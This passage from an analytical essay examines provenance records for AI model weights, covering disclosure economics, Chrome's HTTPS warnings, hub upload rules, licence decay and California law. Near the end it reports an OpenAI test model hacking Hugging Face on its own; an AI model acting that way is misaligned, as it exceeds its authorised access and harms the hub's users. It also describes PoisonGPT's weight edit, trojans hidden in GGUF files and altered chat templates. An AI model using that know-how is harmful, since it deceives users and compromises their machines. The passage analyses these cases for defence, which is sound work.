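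Even if buyers distrust unsigned models, publishers can still tell half-truths. Milgrom's result assumes that the buyer can detect withholding, in effect by verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know". Someone who merges three models can list only two, and the record will still look complete. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the most favourable ones, much as a publisher might fill a model card with the model's best benchmark scores.

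Grossman suggests a warranty for cases where nobody can check quality directly. A carmaker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers will be suspicious of a maker who promises less. A company that sells a model to other companies could promise compensation if the model turned out to have an undeclared parent. Such a promise is unlikely for free downloads, since open-source licences such as MIT disclaim all warranties.

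Signing a model takes a few commands, and naming the model it was built from takes one line. But most people who upload a model to a hub aren't selling it. A student whose fine-tune gets forty downloads gains almost nothing from being trusted more, so even ten minutes spent setting up a key may not be worthwhile.

Any embarrassment Cursor felt about using Kimi doesn't count as a cost in this sense, because it is closer to bad news about the product, at least for customers who object to a Chinese base model. Unraveling is supposed to force companies to disclose bad news.

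Model hubs are probably furthest from meeting the third condition, that users know the publisher has the information. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. A publisher who fine-tunes a model knows which weights they loaded, but may not know where those weights came from and may never have heard of signing or the base-model tag.

Suppose the example has four more publishers, whose models are also worth 100, 70, 40 and 10, but who don't know that records exist. Disclosure is free again, so the informed publishers of the 100 and 70 models disclose. That leaves six silent models with an average value of 45. The informed publisher of the 40 model now prefers silence, because 45 is more than 40, and the informed publisher of the worst model also gets 45, up from 10. Nobody in this example is lying or reasoning badly. These two publishers gain from silence only because buyers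 can't tell them apart from the uninformed ones. Milgrom mentions the case where a buyer can't verify how much information a salesman has as a promising extension, but does not pursue it.

This problem could shrink if upload software signed every model and filled in the parent's name automatically. Fewer publishers could then plausibly claim ignorance, and users would have better reason to distrust models that remained unsigned. The fourth condition is that users would actually distrust them, and economists have tested it.

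### A laboratory test of whether people distrust silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a game in which the first three conditions held by design. The main sessions had 324 participants, who played 45 rounds in anonymous pairs. In each round a computer showed one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the number for free or say nothing, but could not lie. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, senders earned more when the guess was high, and both players knew all the rules, including these payoffs.

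If unraveling worked fully, senders would report every number above 1, and receivers would take silence to mean 1. One group kept the same roles throughout and got no feedback. A second group also got no feedback but switched roles at random. A third switched roles and learned after each round the number, whether the sender had reported it, the receiver's guess and their own earnings.

| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Random roles, no feedback | Random roles, feedback |
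|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average number when the sender was silent | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess when the sender was silent | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

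Unraveling was mostly complete. Senders with a 4 or a 5 nearly always reported it, and receivers treated silence as a bad sign, guessing well below 3, the average of all five numbers. But without feedback, receivers still guessed about half a point too high, so a sender with a 2 earned more, on average, by staying silent.

Receivers underestimated how often senders disclosed. After the 45 rounds, players in the two groups without feedback thought that senders had reported about 27% of the 2s, when the true figure was about 42%, so they overestimated how often silent senders had a 2. Receivers lost about the same share of their possible earnings even when Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten in an extra task. In their online appendix, Jin and colleagues report that another 212 people, at New York University, overestimated silent senders by a similar margin.

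Repeated feedback made receivers' guesses much more accurate. In the last 15 rounds, receivers who got feedback guessed 1.50 on average when the true average was 1.46. Receivers with fixed roles and no feedback were still guessing 2.18 when the true average was 1.59. Senders also responded, and by the last five rounds with feedback they reported every 3 and two thirds of the 2s.

General statistics were no substitute for feedback. After round 45, the experimenters showed the two groups with random roles how often senders had reported each number, then had them play five more rounds. Players who had received no feedback until then guessed 2.13 on average in the five rounds before they saw the figures and 2.17 in the five rounds after. This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make users warier by publishing figures on unsigned models.

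Model users get very little of the feedback that worked. Someone who installs a fine-tune with no stated parent will usually never find out what the parent was, and may never notice a backdoor that acts only on rare inputs. Jin and colleagues suggest that voluntary disclosure may fall short for restaurant kitchen hygiene because customers get no immediate feedback on how clean a kitchen is. A model's ancestry seems at least as hard to observe.

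The experiment may understate how careful professionals are. Most of the participants were undergraduates, and each had to work out alone what silence meant. A company's security team can forbid unsigned models, so its staff don't have to infer anything. Software can apply such a rule for people without a security team, as web browsers have done on a very large scale.

### How Chrome made a missing certificate a warning

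HTTPS is the encrypted version of HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. A site that uses HTTPS has a certificate from a certification authority, an organisation that checks who controls the site's name. Without HTTPS, someone else on the network can read a page or change it on the way.

Chrome used to mark secure connections with an icon and show a neutral one for plain HTTP. In September 2016, Google's *Moving towards a more secure web* announced that from January 2017 Chrome would label HTTP pages "non-secure" if they collected passwords or credit card details, as a first step towards labelling all HTTP pages. Google's reason, quoted by VentureBeat, was that users "do not perceive the lack of a 'secure' icon as a warning". Over half of the pages loaded in desktop Chrome already used HTTPS.

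The label reached all HTTP pages in July 2018. Schechter (2018) announced this step that February in *A secure web is here to stay*, when HTTPS protected over 68% of Chrome traffic on Windows and Android and over 78% on Macs and Chrome OS. WeLiveSecurity (2018) reported that by July, 83 of the top 100 sites used HTTPS by default, up from 37 two years earlier. Smaller sites were slower, and some 540,000 of the top million or so still didn't redirect visitors to HTTPS. SecurityWeek reported that Google also planned to remove the green "Secure" label from HTTPS pages in September 2018, so that Chrome would label only insecure connections.

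*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS rose from 30–45% of page visits in Chrome in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 and then levelled off. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced in October 2026 that Chrome now asks all users for permission before it makes an insecure connection. It explains that people can overlook a label, and that the label appears only after the connection has exposed the user's data.

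The HTTPS precedent gives the reply some support. A single browser maker began warning users about sites without HTTPS, and nearly every site now has it. It is unclear how much the warnings contributed, because HTTPS was already spreading before they began in January 2017, and certificates for public sites became free and easy to get.

Google waited until most web traffic was encrypted before it labelled all unencrypted sites, and until nearly all traffic was encrypted before it interrupted people with warnings. DeBlasio and colleagues write that while HTTP was still common, a label was the strongest warning possible "without breaking the user's experience". In a trial of the setting that interrupts people, the median user saw less than one warning a week. If a hub put a warning on most of its models, users would soon learn to ignore it. Warnings could therefore help to finish a move to signing,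 but publishers would need some other reason to start.

The sites that kept using HTTP also differ from publishers who strip records. Thompson and colleagues found that for many of these organisations, switching was not especially hard but "simply has not received attention". A warning works well in such cases. It would also work on careless model publishers, which would be useful because their missing records make it harder to notice when others leave records out deliberately. It would do much less against a malicious publisher, who can sign from a new account just as a fraudster can get a certificate for a new website.

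### Who could impose a default on model weights

Google can change the rules for websites by itself because so many people use Chrome. Android Authority's *Say goodbye to unsafe websites as Chrome makes key decision* (2025) notes that other browsers already had modes similar to Chrome's, but that Chrome's scale made its decision significant. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gave site operators until 15 March 2027 to replace any certificate that depends on a certification authority using an ECDSA P-256 key. Visitors to sites that miss the deadline will see a full-page warning.

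Nobody has this much power over model weights. *Sentry* (2025) lists Hugging Face, Kaggle, ModelScope and the ONNX Model Zoo among the hubs that distribute models, and *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) compares five hubs with different safeguards. Hugging Face, for example, scans uploads for malware. PyTorch Hub lets users load a model from a GitHub repository with one command, so they would never see a warning on a hub's web page. Chrome also checks a site's certificate whenever it makes a secure connection, but someone who has downloaded a model can run it for years, in any compatible program, without contacting a hub again.

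Hugging Face probably comes closest. It could label unsigned models on its pages without requiring anyone to sign, which would be milder than the mandates the second reply proposes. Users who download models by script would miss the label unless the download software also displayed it.

Ordinary software packages are a closer comparison than websites, and signing has a mixed record there. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that the Linux distributions Debian and Fedora take source code from vetted contributors, build the packages on their own machines and sign them. They also supply the installer that checks the signature, so they can impose a default much as Google can. Registries for programming languages accept packages from anyone with an account, as model hubs do. In *Package managers have an integrity problem*, Ryan (2026) reports that signatures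 are common but not commonly checked. He tested 25 popular package managers, the programs that download and install packages, and found that only two verified the integrity of every package they downloaded.

PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, has recently made its records easier to see. OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (2026) describes a new security tab and clearer signs of where a package came from. These help people who look for them, but they are closer to Chrome's old "secure" icon than to its warning. Google found that users don't notice when such an icon is missing.

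A default is easiest to impose inside a single organisation. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* describes a Sigstore tool for Kubernetes, which companies use to run software across many machines. The tool checks a model's signature before the model starts, but only for jobs that someone has labelled for checking. A company could make the check compulsory for every model it runs, and publishers who wanted its business would then have to sign their models. Publishers whose users run models on home computers would not face that pressure.

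## The reply that model hubs can require records

The second reply to the argument is that model hubs should reject any upload that lacks a signature or a stated parent. This reply denies premise 1, that keeping a record is optional. People who run models at home have no security team to insist on signatures, but most of them download from a hub. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, 2026) describes how the sharing of language models has shifted to centralised hubs, most notably Hugging Face. If Hugging Face alone adopted this rule, almost anyone releasing an open model would have to supply both a signature and a stated parent or go elsewhere.

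How much a record requirement would achieve depends on what the hub checks. The hub could check that a record is present, that it matches the uploaded files, or that it is true.

### What a hub could check

The hub can make sure a record is present by rejecting any upload that lacks a signature file or leaves the base-model field blank. Software can easily do this for every upload. But publisher B, who wants to release A's model without A's name, can pass this check by signing with its own key and entering "none" as the base model, though B can no longer claim that it forgot to include a record.

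The field has to accept "none", because some people train from scratch. Whether it should also accept "unknown" is harder to decide. Someone who merges two models they found on a forum may not know what those models came from, and without that option they would have to guess. But "unknown" is also the safest answer for a publisher who is hiding a parent model, because it is hard to prove what they knew.

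Checking agreement takes more work. In the process that Sigstore proposes, the training system uploads its certificate and proof of the public log entry along with the model, so the hub can verify the signature itself. The hub can also hash each new file and look for the same digest among the files it already hosts, including A's. That would catch an exact copy under a new name even if no one suspected it, but B can still avoid a match by changing a single weight.

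The configuration file and the model card also contain clues about a model's parent. If a publisher declares no parent but the configuration file gives the architecture as `DeepseekV3ForCausalLM`, the hub could ask the publisher about it. The hub shouldn't reject the upload, because someone could have trained new weights in that architecture. Ajibode already extracts setting names from configuration files as part of a method for filling in missing metadata.

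*Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple program on the model cards of 2,055 derivative models, 94% of them fine-tunes. The cards had no metadata, including any base-model tag, because it had been removed for the test. The program listed the model names in the remaining text in order of appearance. The correct parent was on the list for 54.3% of the models, almost always as the first name. A hub could use a program like this to suggest a parent and ask the publisher to confirm it. However, the test covered only models whose parent was already known. Publishers who leave the tag blank may well write less in the card too, and those who are hiding the parent won't mention it there.

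To check whether a record is true, the hub would have to compare the model's weights with those of possible parents. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that does this in about two minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model, so computing time alone probably wouldn't stop a hub from testing new uploads. The tool reports an inconsistency only when the weights contradict a stated parent. It doesn't count a missing tag as an inconsistency, so requiring publishers to name a parent would give it more to check.

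A hub that required only a licence and a model card would have accepted Rakuten AI 3.0, which had both. If the hub had also required a parent field, Rakuten would have had to enter something there. Checking the record against the configuration file would have turned up DeepSeek's name before the release instead of a day after it.

### What hubs do now

NVIDIA comes closest to a signing requirement, but only for its own releases in its NGC catalogue. NVIDIA says it was the first major hub to offer signing. A "Signed" badge appears on the model's page, and users can check the signature against NVIDIA's public certificate. The example in NVIDIA's announcement is Meta's Llama 3.1. The check shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, but users have to trust NVIDIA that they are Meta's. Since NVIDIA is both publisher and host, it is in much the same position as a Linux distribution that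 signs its own packages, and it hasn't had to impose the rule on outside uploaders.

Google's Kaggle has worked on signing the models its users upload. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says OpenSSF and its partners integrated signing into Kaggle, but it calls the work an experiment and describes a prototype, so it is unclear how many Kaggle models carry a signature today. In the prototype, publishers upload models as usual. The hub vouches for the account, signs the files by Sigstore's keyless method, then verifies the signature and displays the result. Access controls prevent outsiders from signing in an organisation's name.

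This removes most of the effort of signing, which was one obstacle to the first reply. But if a hub signs everything automatically, it will also sign A's model when B uploads it, and the hub will have no unsigned models for users to distrust. The signature would still tie each upload to an account, which helps against impostors. OpenSSF gives the example of a user who wonders whether a model came from Meta or from a spoofed account.

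Hugging Face still requires neither a signature nor a parent, and Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* only recommends naming the base model.

In June 2026 Hugging Face added a way to publish models from automated build systems, which run scripted jobs on services such as GitHub. Its *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) says a job can now upload a model without a stored secret, and compares the feature to "trusted publishing" on PyPI and npm, a registry for JavaScript packages. PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* explains that in trusted publishing the build service issues a token identifying the user or workflow, which the registry uses to determine whether to allow publishing. The hub can therefore identify the job that uploaded the weights, but not the weights that job started from. Publishers can also still upload by hand.

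In mid-November 2026, the newest entries in Hugging Face's *Changelog* covered search, passkeys and a viewer for 3D files. None of them required uploads to include a provenance record.

### The "Base only" filter

A recent change at Hugging Face may reward publishers who don't name a model's parent. In May 2026 the site added a "Base only" switch to the page where users browse models. According to Hugging Face's *Filter Models page by Base Models only* (2026), the switch hides every fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantization and leaves "just the original base models".

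To do this, Hugging Face has to identify which models are derivatives. It can use the base-model tag, but its documentation doesn't describe any way to identify a parent model that the uploader hasn't stated. A fine-tune with a blank tag therefore presumably stays on the list of base models. The announcement doesn't mention undeclared derivatives, though, and Hugging Face may catch some of them in another way.

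If the inference is right, a fine-tune of DeepSeek V3 with no stated parent would appear next to DeepSeek V3 as an original model, while one whose publisher honestly filled in the tag would be left off the page. For a publisher who wants to be listed, $c$, the cost of removing the record, would be negative.

Hugging Face could fix this by limiting the filter to models whose publishers have declared that there is no parent. Anyone hiding a parent would then have to lie to get the listing. A student who didn't care about the listing could still upload a model without filling in anything.

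### How quickly licence restrictions disappear

Hugging Face has no mandatory rule to study, so the best evidence on what one might do comes from a simulation. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulation, which is based on a survey of the whole site. The researchers tracked licence terms, which depend on the next publisher's cooperation much as a base-model tag does. Some model licences forbid harmful uses such as surveillance or malware, and these bans are meant to cover derivatives too. Xu and colleagues asked how long such a ban stays visible as people build on each other's models.

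They started with all 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. To find each model's parents, they first read the base-model tags and other metadata. They then searched the model cards for links and for phrases such as "fine-tuned from", and used clues in repository names, such as the ending "-GGUF". They discarded any candidate parent that they couldn't match to a repository in the full list. The resulting map had 1,033,781 links between models and their parents.

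To test the map, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5 read the pages of 417 repositories and name the parents. Its answers matched the map closely, with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly added links) of 94%. The map was less accurate for models where GPT-5 found no parent, and correctly left only 69% of them without one. Both the map and GPT-5 relied on what publishers had written, so the test shows how well the team read the pages, not whether the pages are true.

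A program then classified each licence by looking for prohibitions near words for particular harms. Xu and colleagues checked it against 200 licences that a person and GPT-5 had labelled. The program found 91% of the restrictive licences, and 96% of those it flagged were restrictive. On the map, they found 1,916 models that had a restrictive licence and no parent, with 133,812 descendants within ten steps.

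The share of descendants that still show a restriction halves every 1.31 steps. If it followed a curve with exactly that half-life,

$$R(h) = 2^{-h/1.31},$$

where $h$ is the number of steps from the original model, then 59% of direct derivatives would show the restriction, 35% of the next generation and 20% of the one after that.

Xu and colleagues also measured how many descendants a reader could still judge from public pages. A model fails this test if its own licence or any ancestor's is missing or unrecognisable, or if it merges models with conflicting licences and there is too little evidence to settle the conflict. Only 38% of direct derivatives pass. The share is sometimes above half between the second and fourth steps, then falls to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. The seventh step is therefore what Xu and colleagues call the "governance horizon", the first step at which the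 share is 20% or less.

The seven-step horizon understates the problem. With a cut-off of 40% instead of 20%, the horizon would be one step, as the supplement to the paper shows. For most direct derivatives of a restricted model, a reader already can't tell from public pages which terms apply.

Merging seems to make restrictions slightly more likely to disappear. When all the parents' classified licences were restrictive, 4.5% of merged models had a permissive licence such as MIT. When the parents' licences were mixed, 6.6% did. The gap remained after Xu and colleagues matched merges with similar numbers of parents and similarly sized families, but they couldn't rule out that differences in the models' ages explain part of it.

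They then checked whether the same thing happens to ordinary software on PyPI. They started with packages under the GPL, a licence that requires derivative works to keep its terms, and scored the licences of packages that depend on them from 0 (permissive) to 1 (as strict as the GPL). The average fell from 1 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth step. It rose to 0.78 at the sixth, but only 80 packages were left.

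Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to Python packages listing their dependencies in machine-readable files. The installer also uses these lists to decide what else to download, so a package that leaves out a dependency may not run, whereas a model still runs without a base-model tag.

The comparison is rough, though. The PyPI figures measure how strict the licences are and exclude packages with no recognisable licence, while models fail the readability test mainly because their licences are missing. This difference in method may explain some of the contrast.

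### What the simulated hub rules achieved

Xu and colleagues simulated three rules that a hub could apply to models with no recognisable licence:

- **Strictest ancestor:** the model inherits the strictest terms found among its ancestors.
- **Unanimous ancestors:** the model inherits its ancestors' terms only if they all agree.
- **Mandatory declaration:** the model inherits terms where it can, and the hub marks it as restrictive if there is nothing to inherit.

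They varied the enforcement rate, meaning the share of these models that the rule reaches, and ran each version 500 times with a different random selection. The table gives the average governance horizon in steps.

| Enforcement rate | Strictest ancestor | Unanimous ancestors | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 8.4 | 19.8 |
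| 100% | over 30 | over 30 | over 30 |

At 75%, individual results varied widely around the averages, depending on which models the hub happened to reach. The horizon ranged from 7 steps to more than 30 under either inheritance rule, and from 8 to more than 30 under mandatory declaration.

Partial enforcement does little because one missing licence makes every model below it ambiguous. Suppose four models in a chain have no licence. A hub with a 75% chance of reaching each one will fix all four only 32% of the time, and a hub with a 50% chance will fix them all 6% of the time. A model without a licence also can't inherit one if none of its ancestors has a recognisable licence.

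Mandatory declaration does better partly because it always produces an answer. When a model has no licence to inherit, the simulated hub marks it as restrictive and the simulation counts the gap as filled, although nobody has learned anything about the model. A student who meant to let everyone use a model might find it marked as restricted. Marking models as restrictive could still be a sensible default for licences, since it gives anyone who wants permissive terms a reason to declare them. A default can't work for lineage, because a hub can set the terms for an unlicensed model on its site but can't decide which model it was derived from.

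A bigger limitation for the argument about deniability is that the map contains only parents that publishers named or that Xu and colleagues could infer from the pages. If a publisher hid the parent, the model appears as an original with no ancestors. It isn't among the 133,812 descendants, so any restriction its publisher dropped doesn't count towards the decline, and the true loss is probably faster. None of the three rules would change such a model, provided it had a recognisable licence. A release like Rakuten AI 3.0, with an Apache 2.0 licence and no stated parent, would count as fully documented from the start.

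Xu and colleagues conclude that tracing long chains of models will require records that carry over whenever one model is derived from another. They suggest signed chains of licences, marks embedded in the weights, and registries in which platforms record each derivation regardless of what the publisher discloses. B would still have to add the next signature to a signed chain. A registry would require the platform to observe the derivation, which a hub can't do if B fine-tunes the model on B's own machines. Marks in the weights would have to survive the fine-tuning and any attempt to remove them.

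### A legal duty on hubs in California

Legislators could also require hubs to check uploads, and California has passed a law of roughly this kind. *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), available in AGORA's archive of AI laws, was signed in October 2025 and amends the state's AI Transparency Act. From 1 January 2027, a hosting platform must not "knowingly make available" a generative AI system that doesn't place the disclosures required by the Act. The law defines a hosting platform as any website or application from which Californians can download such a system's source code or weights, whether free or paid, which clearly covers Hugging Face.

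The disclosures concern the content a model generates. The law firm Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025) explains that each output must carry a hidden mark. As far as is feasible, the mark must state the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier, and must be extremely hard to remove. Providers must also give users the option of a visible label. None of this identifies the model's parent. If B released A's model as its own, B could presumably comply with a mark that named only B.

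AB 853 prohibits large online platforms, such as social networks, from knowingly stripping provenance data or digital signatures from uploaded content, as far as technically feasible. It has no such rule for someone who republishes a model without its records.

The word "knowingly" limits what the law requires of hubs. Hugging Face can't know much about most of the models it hosts. If a future law on lineage used the same word, it would mainly apply after somebody else had found and reported a model's hidden parent. It might also give a hub's operator a reason not to look too closely. Violations carry a civil penalty of $5,000. Each day counts as a separate violation for AI providers, large platforms and makers of recording devices, but that clause doesn't list hosting platforms.

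Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000, which amends the Act again, took effect on 30 September 2026. The duty to mark content used to apply only to producers of systems with more than a million monthly users, but now applies to producers of any generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. The Act could therefore cover many more of the models on hubs. SB 1000 also rewrote other parts of the Act, so hubs' duties in January may differ from those in the 2025 wording.

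### How publishers could respond to a requirement

If model hubs required a parent field, a publisher who wanted to hide the parent would have to lie. This matters most to a company that publishes under its own name. In the earlier example, silence was the better choice whenever the chance of discovery was below 80%. If the loss from being caught lying is twice the gain, instead of a quarter of it, lying is worthwhile only when that chance is below one in three. A malicious publisher with a disposable account has much less to lose, but often has reason to name the real parent anyway.

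Requiring records would also make a false record weaker evidence that somebody meant to deceive. Publishers who don't care about the field can now leave it blank, but if the hub rejected blanks, some of them would enter whatever it accepted. *TensorDex* (2026), a paper on storing large collections of models, reports that Hugging Face users often copy metadata from other repositories or edit it in ways that misstate a model's lineage.

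Publishers who dislike the rule could move to another host, such as ModelScope or their own website. Hugging Face's release checklist says that most users discover models through social media, chat channels and newsletters, and a link posted there can point anywhere. But publishers who left would lose Hugging Face's download tracking, its promotion of popular models and the ready-made code it shows users for running them. A well-known company could do without these more easily than an attacker who needs strangers to come across a file on a familiar site.

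Hubs also compete for uploads, so the first to impose a strict rule would risk losing publishers to the others. A law that covered every host, as California's definition tries to do, would reduce that risk, but it would be hard to enforce against a small site abroad.

An upload requirement has no effect on a model that nobody uploads, such as Cursor's Composer 2. AB 853's rule for hosting platforms has the same gap, because it covers only systems that people can download.

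Requiring records would mostly burden honest publishers, though the burden could be light. The hub could sign the files automatically and suggest a parent model from the model card for the publisher to confirm. Hugging Face already offers an add-on that lets a coding agent handle the upload, the model card and the metadata. Mistaken rejections would be worse for a small publisher than filling in the form. If a hub blocked every upload whose configuration resembled a known model's, a student who had trained new weights in a published architecture would have to prove that they weren't derived from that model. It would be fairer to block only uploads with blank fields and to ask the publisher about apparent contradictions.

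The hub would also have to decide how to treat models already on the site, since many of their owners will never return to fill in a form. If the rule applied only to new uploads, an honest publisher could correctly name the older model they built on, but that model's page might still not name its own parent.

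## The reply that records mainly protect downstream users

Some defenders of voluntary records think a provenance record is for the person who downloads a model, and that it succeeds if that person can tell whose model they have. They therefore reject premise 5, that records are for keeping watch on publishers with something to hide. If they are right, hubs don't need to force reluctant publishers to provide records.

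The organisations behind model signing also describe it as a way to protect users. Google says the signing tool lets users verify that the model in an application is exactly the one its developers created. CoSAI says users need a way to check that files are what the producer intended to release. Neither aim depends on the cooperation of a republisher who doesn't want the producer's name on the model.

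If publisher B uploads A's model without A's signature, B can't prove that the model is A's, and so can't use A's reputation to attract careful users. Someone who wants A's model and looks for A's signature will go elsewhere. On this view the system has worked, because nobody who checked for A's signature ended up with a file that A didn't release.

In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) aim to use signing to detect attacks on models rather than prevent them, because they think technical prevention is difficult, if not impossible. Their precedent is Certificate Transparency, which was a response to the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a certification authority for websites. Public logs now list the certificates that authorities issue, and a site's owner can check them for any they didn't request. The logs don't stop anyone from issuing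 a bad certificate, but they give the owner evidence against whoever issued it.

### Tampering between the publisher and the user

Anyone who can write to a publisher's page on a hub can replace the model there, whether they are a malicious hub employee, an intruder, or someone who has stolen the publisher's login. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could have let strangers upload files under other people's names. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face itself, acting on its own, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). After a break-in at a hub, a signature lets users check the files they downloaded without relying on the hub.

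Signing works well against this kind of attacker, who can change the files but doesn't have the publisher's key. CoSAI says signing completely eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model, but that is true only for users who check the signature, and only if the publisher signs before uploading. If a hub signs automatically for whoever is logged in, as in Kaggle's prototype, someone with a stolen login could presumably get a valid signature on a malicious file. The real publisher would then have to spot the unfamiliar entry in the public log.

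A signature also protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and other small files that accompany the weights. Signing the weights alone doesn't stop it, but signing the whole release does, provided the user verifies all of it when running the model. The paper reports that people rarely sign whole releases on open hubs because they treat templates and configuration files as editable.

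A signature doesn't protect downstream users when the publisher is the attacker. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. The main campaign hid a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, at the end of GGUF files. It later changed the chat template, the text that surrounds each of the user's messages, so that the model would print the command that unpacks the trojan. Defenders of the reply can answer that a signature would at least have shown users a stranger's name, which is a reason not to run the file.

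### Impersonation and the PoisonGPT demonstration

Many attackers prefer to use a name that people trust. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports on fake copies of Alibaba's Qwen2 on Hugging Face. One of the most popular contained no neural network. Sina's *HuggingFace现山寨OpenAI模型项目，内含恶意木马* (2026) describes a repository, "Open-OSS/privacy-filter", that posed as an OpenAI project and contained a trojan.

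An earlier demonstration shows how hard a fake can be to recognise from its behaviour. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin described how their company, Mithril Security, altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. They used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a technique that can change one fact stored in a model's weights, to make the model generate the false claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. They then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

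The altered model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. A hub that tested uploads by asking them questions would have been very unlikely to ask about the moon landing. Comparing digests would have revealed the change immediately, which supports the reply.

Huynh and Hardouin thought the impersonation was easy to defend against, because it relied on users misreading or mistyping a name. Hugging Face already prevented outsiders from uploading under EleutherAI's real name, and it disabled the fake repository after the two admitted what it was. In a news report in the AI Incident Database, Huynh said Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but hadn't mentioned it would upload the model. Mithril had a commercial interest in the problem, because it was about to launch a tool for proving where models come from. But it published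 its code, so others could repeat the edit.

The OpenSSF signing tool didn't reach version 1.0 until two years later. Suppose, though, that EleutherAI had signed GPT-J-6B, and that a user had looked for the signature on the fake page. The impostor would have had three options:

- **Leave the signature out.** The user would have had nothing to verify, which is suspicious if they know that EleutherAI signs its models.
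- **Copy EleutherAI's signature.** The check would have failed, because the edit changed the weights.
- **Sign with a different key.** The check would have failed if the user had told the tool to expect EleutherAI.

However, a user who overlooks a missing "h" in a repository's name might also copy the signer's identity from the same page, and the impostor's signature would then pass verification. To be safe, the user would have to get EleutherAI's identity from another source, such as the group's website.

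A user who didn't check at all would have got a chatbot that answered nearly every question just as the original did.

### Finding affected models after someone discovers a flaw

A model can be exactly what its publisher released and still have an unknown flaw. When somebody finds the flaw, the people who use the model or have built on it need to know. Voluntary records can be very useful here, because most of these people have nothing to hide and would want the warning.

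Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security company's database listed as unsafe, for example because opening the file could run hidden code. They found 3,757 of them mentioned in code on GitHub. They also used base-model tags to find derivatives, and found that publishers had named 136 of the unsafe models as parents of 419 others, which had been downloaded 22,963 times in total.

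One of the 136 was distilbert-student, a model that classifies the sentiment of text. The database had flagged it because files in its format can run code when loaded. Of its 24 declared derivatives, only four had switched to a safer format. Someone who wanted to warn the publishers of the other 20 could find those models through their tags.

Nguyen and colleagues say their counts are probably too low because people document only some of their reuse. A fine-tune with a blank tag might have the same flaw, but it isn't counted among the 419.

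### Friedman and Leiserson's plan to make buyers ask

*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, proposes a way to get more of these records written. Friedman previously led the US government's work on software bills of materials. The memo argues that AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) would help organisations respond quickly to new flaws and give suppliers a reason to avoid poorly sourced models and data.

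One obstacle is the lack of agreement on what an AIBOM must contain. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies have published 48 "minimum elements", but none is mandatory. Friedman and Leiserson suggest a shorter list to start from. For a model, it includes the name, version, licence and digest, with separate entries for the supplier (where the model came from), the origin (who created it) and the lineage (which models it derives from). B therefore couldn't complete the record just by naming itself as the supplier.

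If a supplier doesn't know something or won't disclose it, Friedman and Leiserson want the record to mark it as a "known unknown". A reader could then distinguish a model with no parent from one whose parent nobody has recorded.

They want buyers, especially governments, to create the demand. Their draft contract clause requires a contractor to keep an inventory of every component in the AI systems it supplies, including models, so it can quickly tell whether a new flaw affects them. At first the contractor could keep the inventory to itself and answer questions about it. Contracts would require a full AIBOM only after a working group had agreed on its contents, and the draft legislation allows 540 days for that.

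Buyers already ask for similar information about other products. The payment card industry's security standard requires an inventory of third-party software components, and US government contractors must certify that they don't use hardware components from three particular Chinese companies. A customer could ask Cursor the same kind of question about Composer 2.

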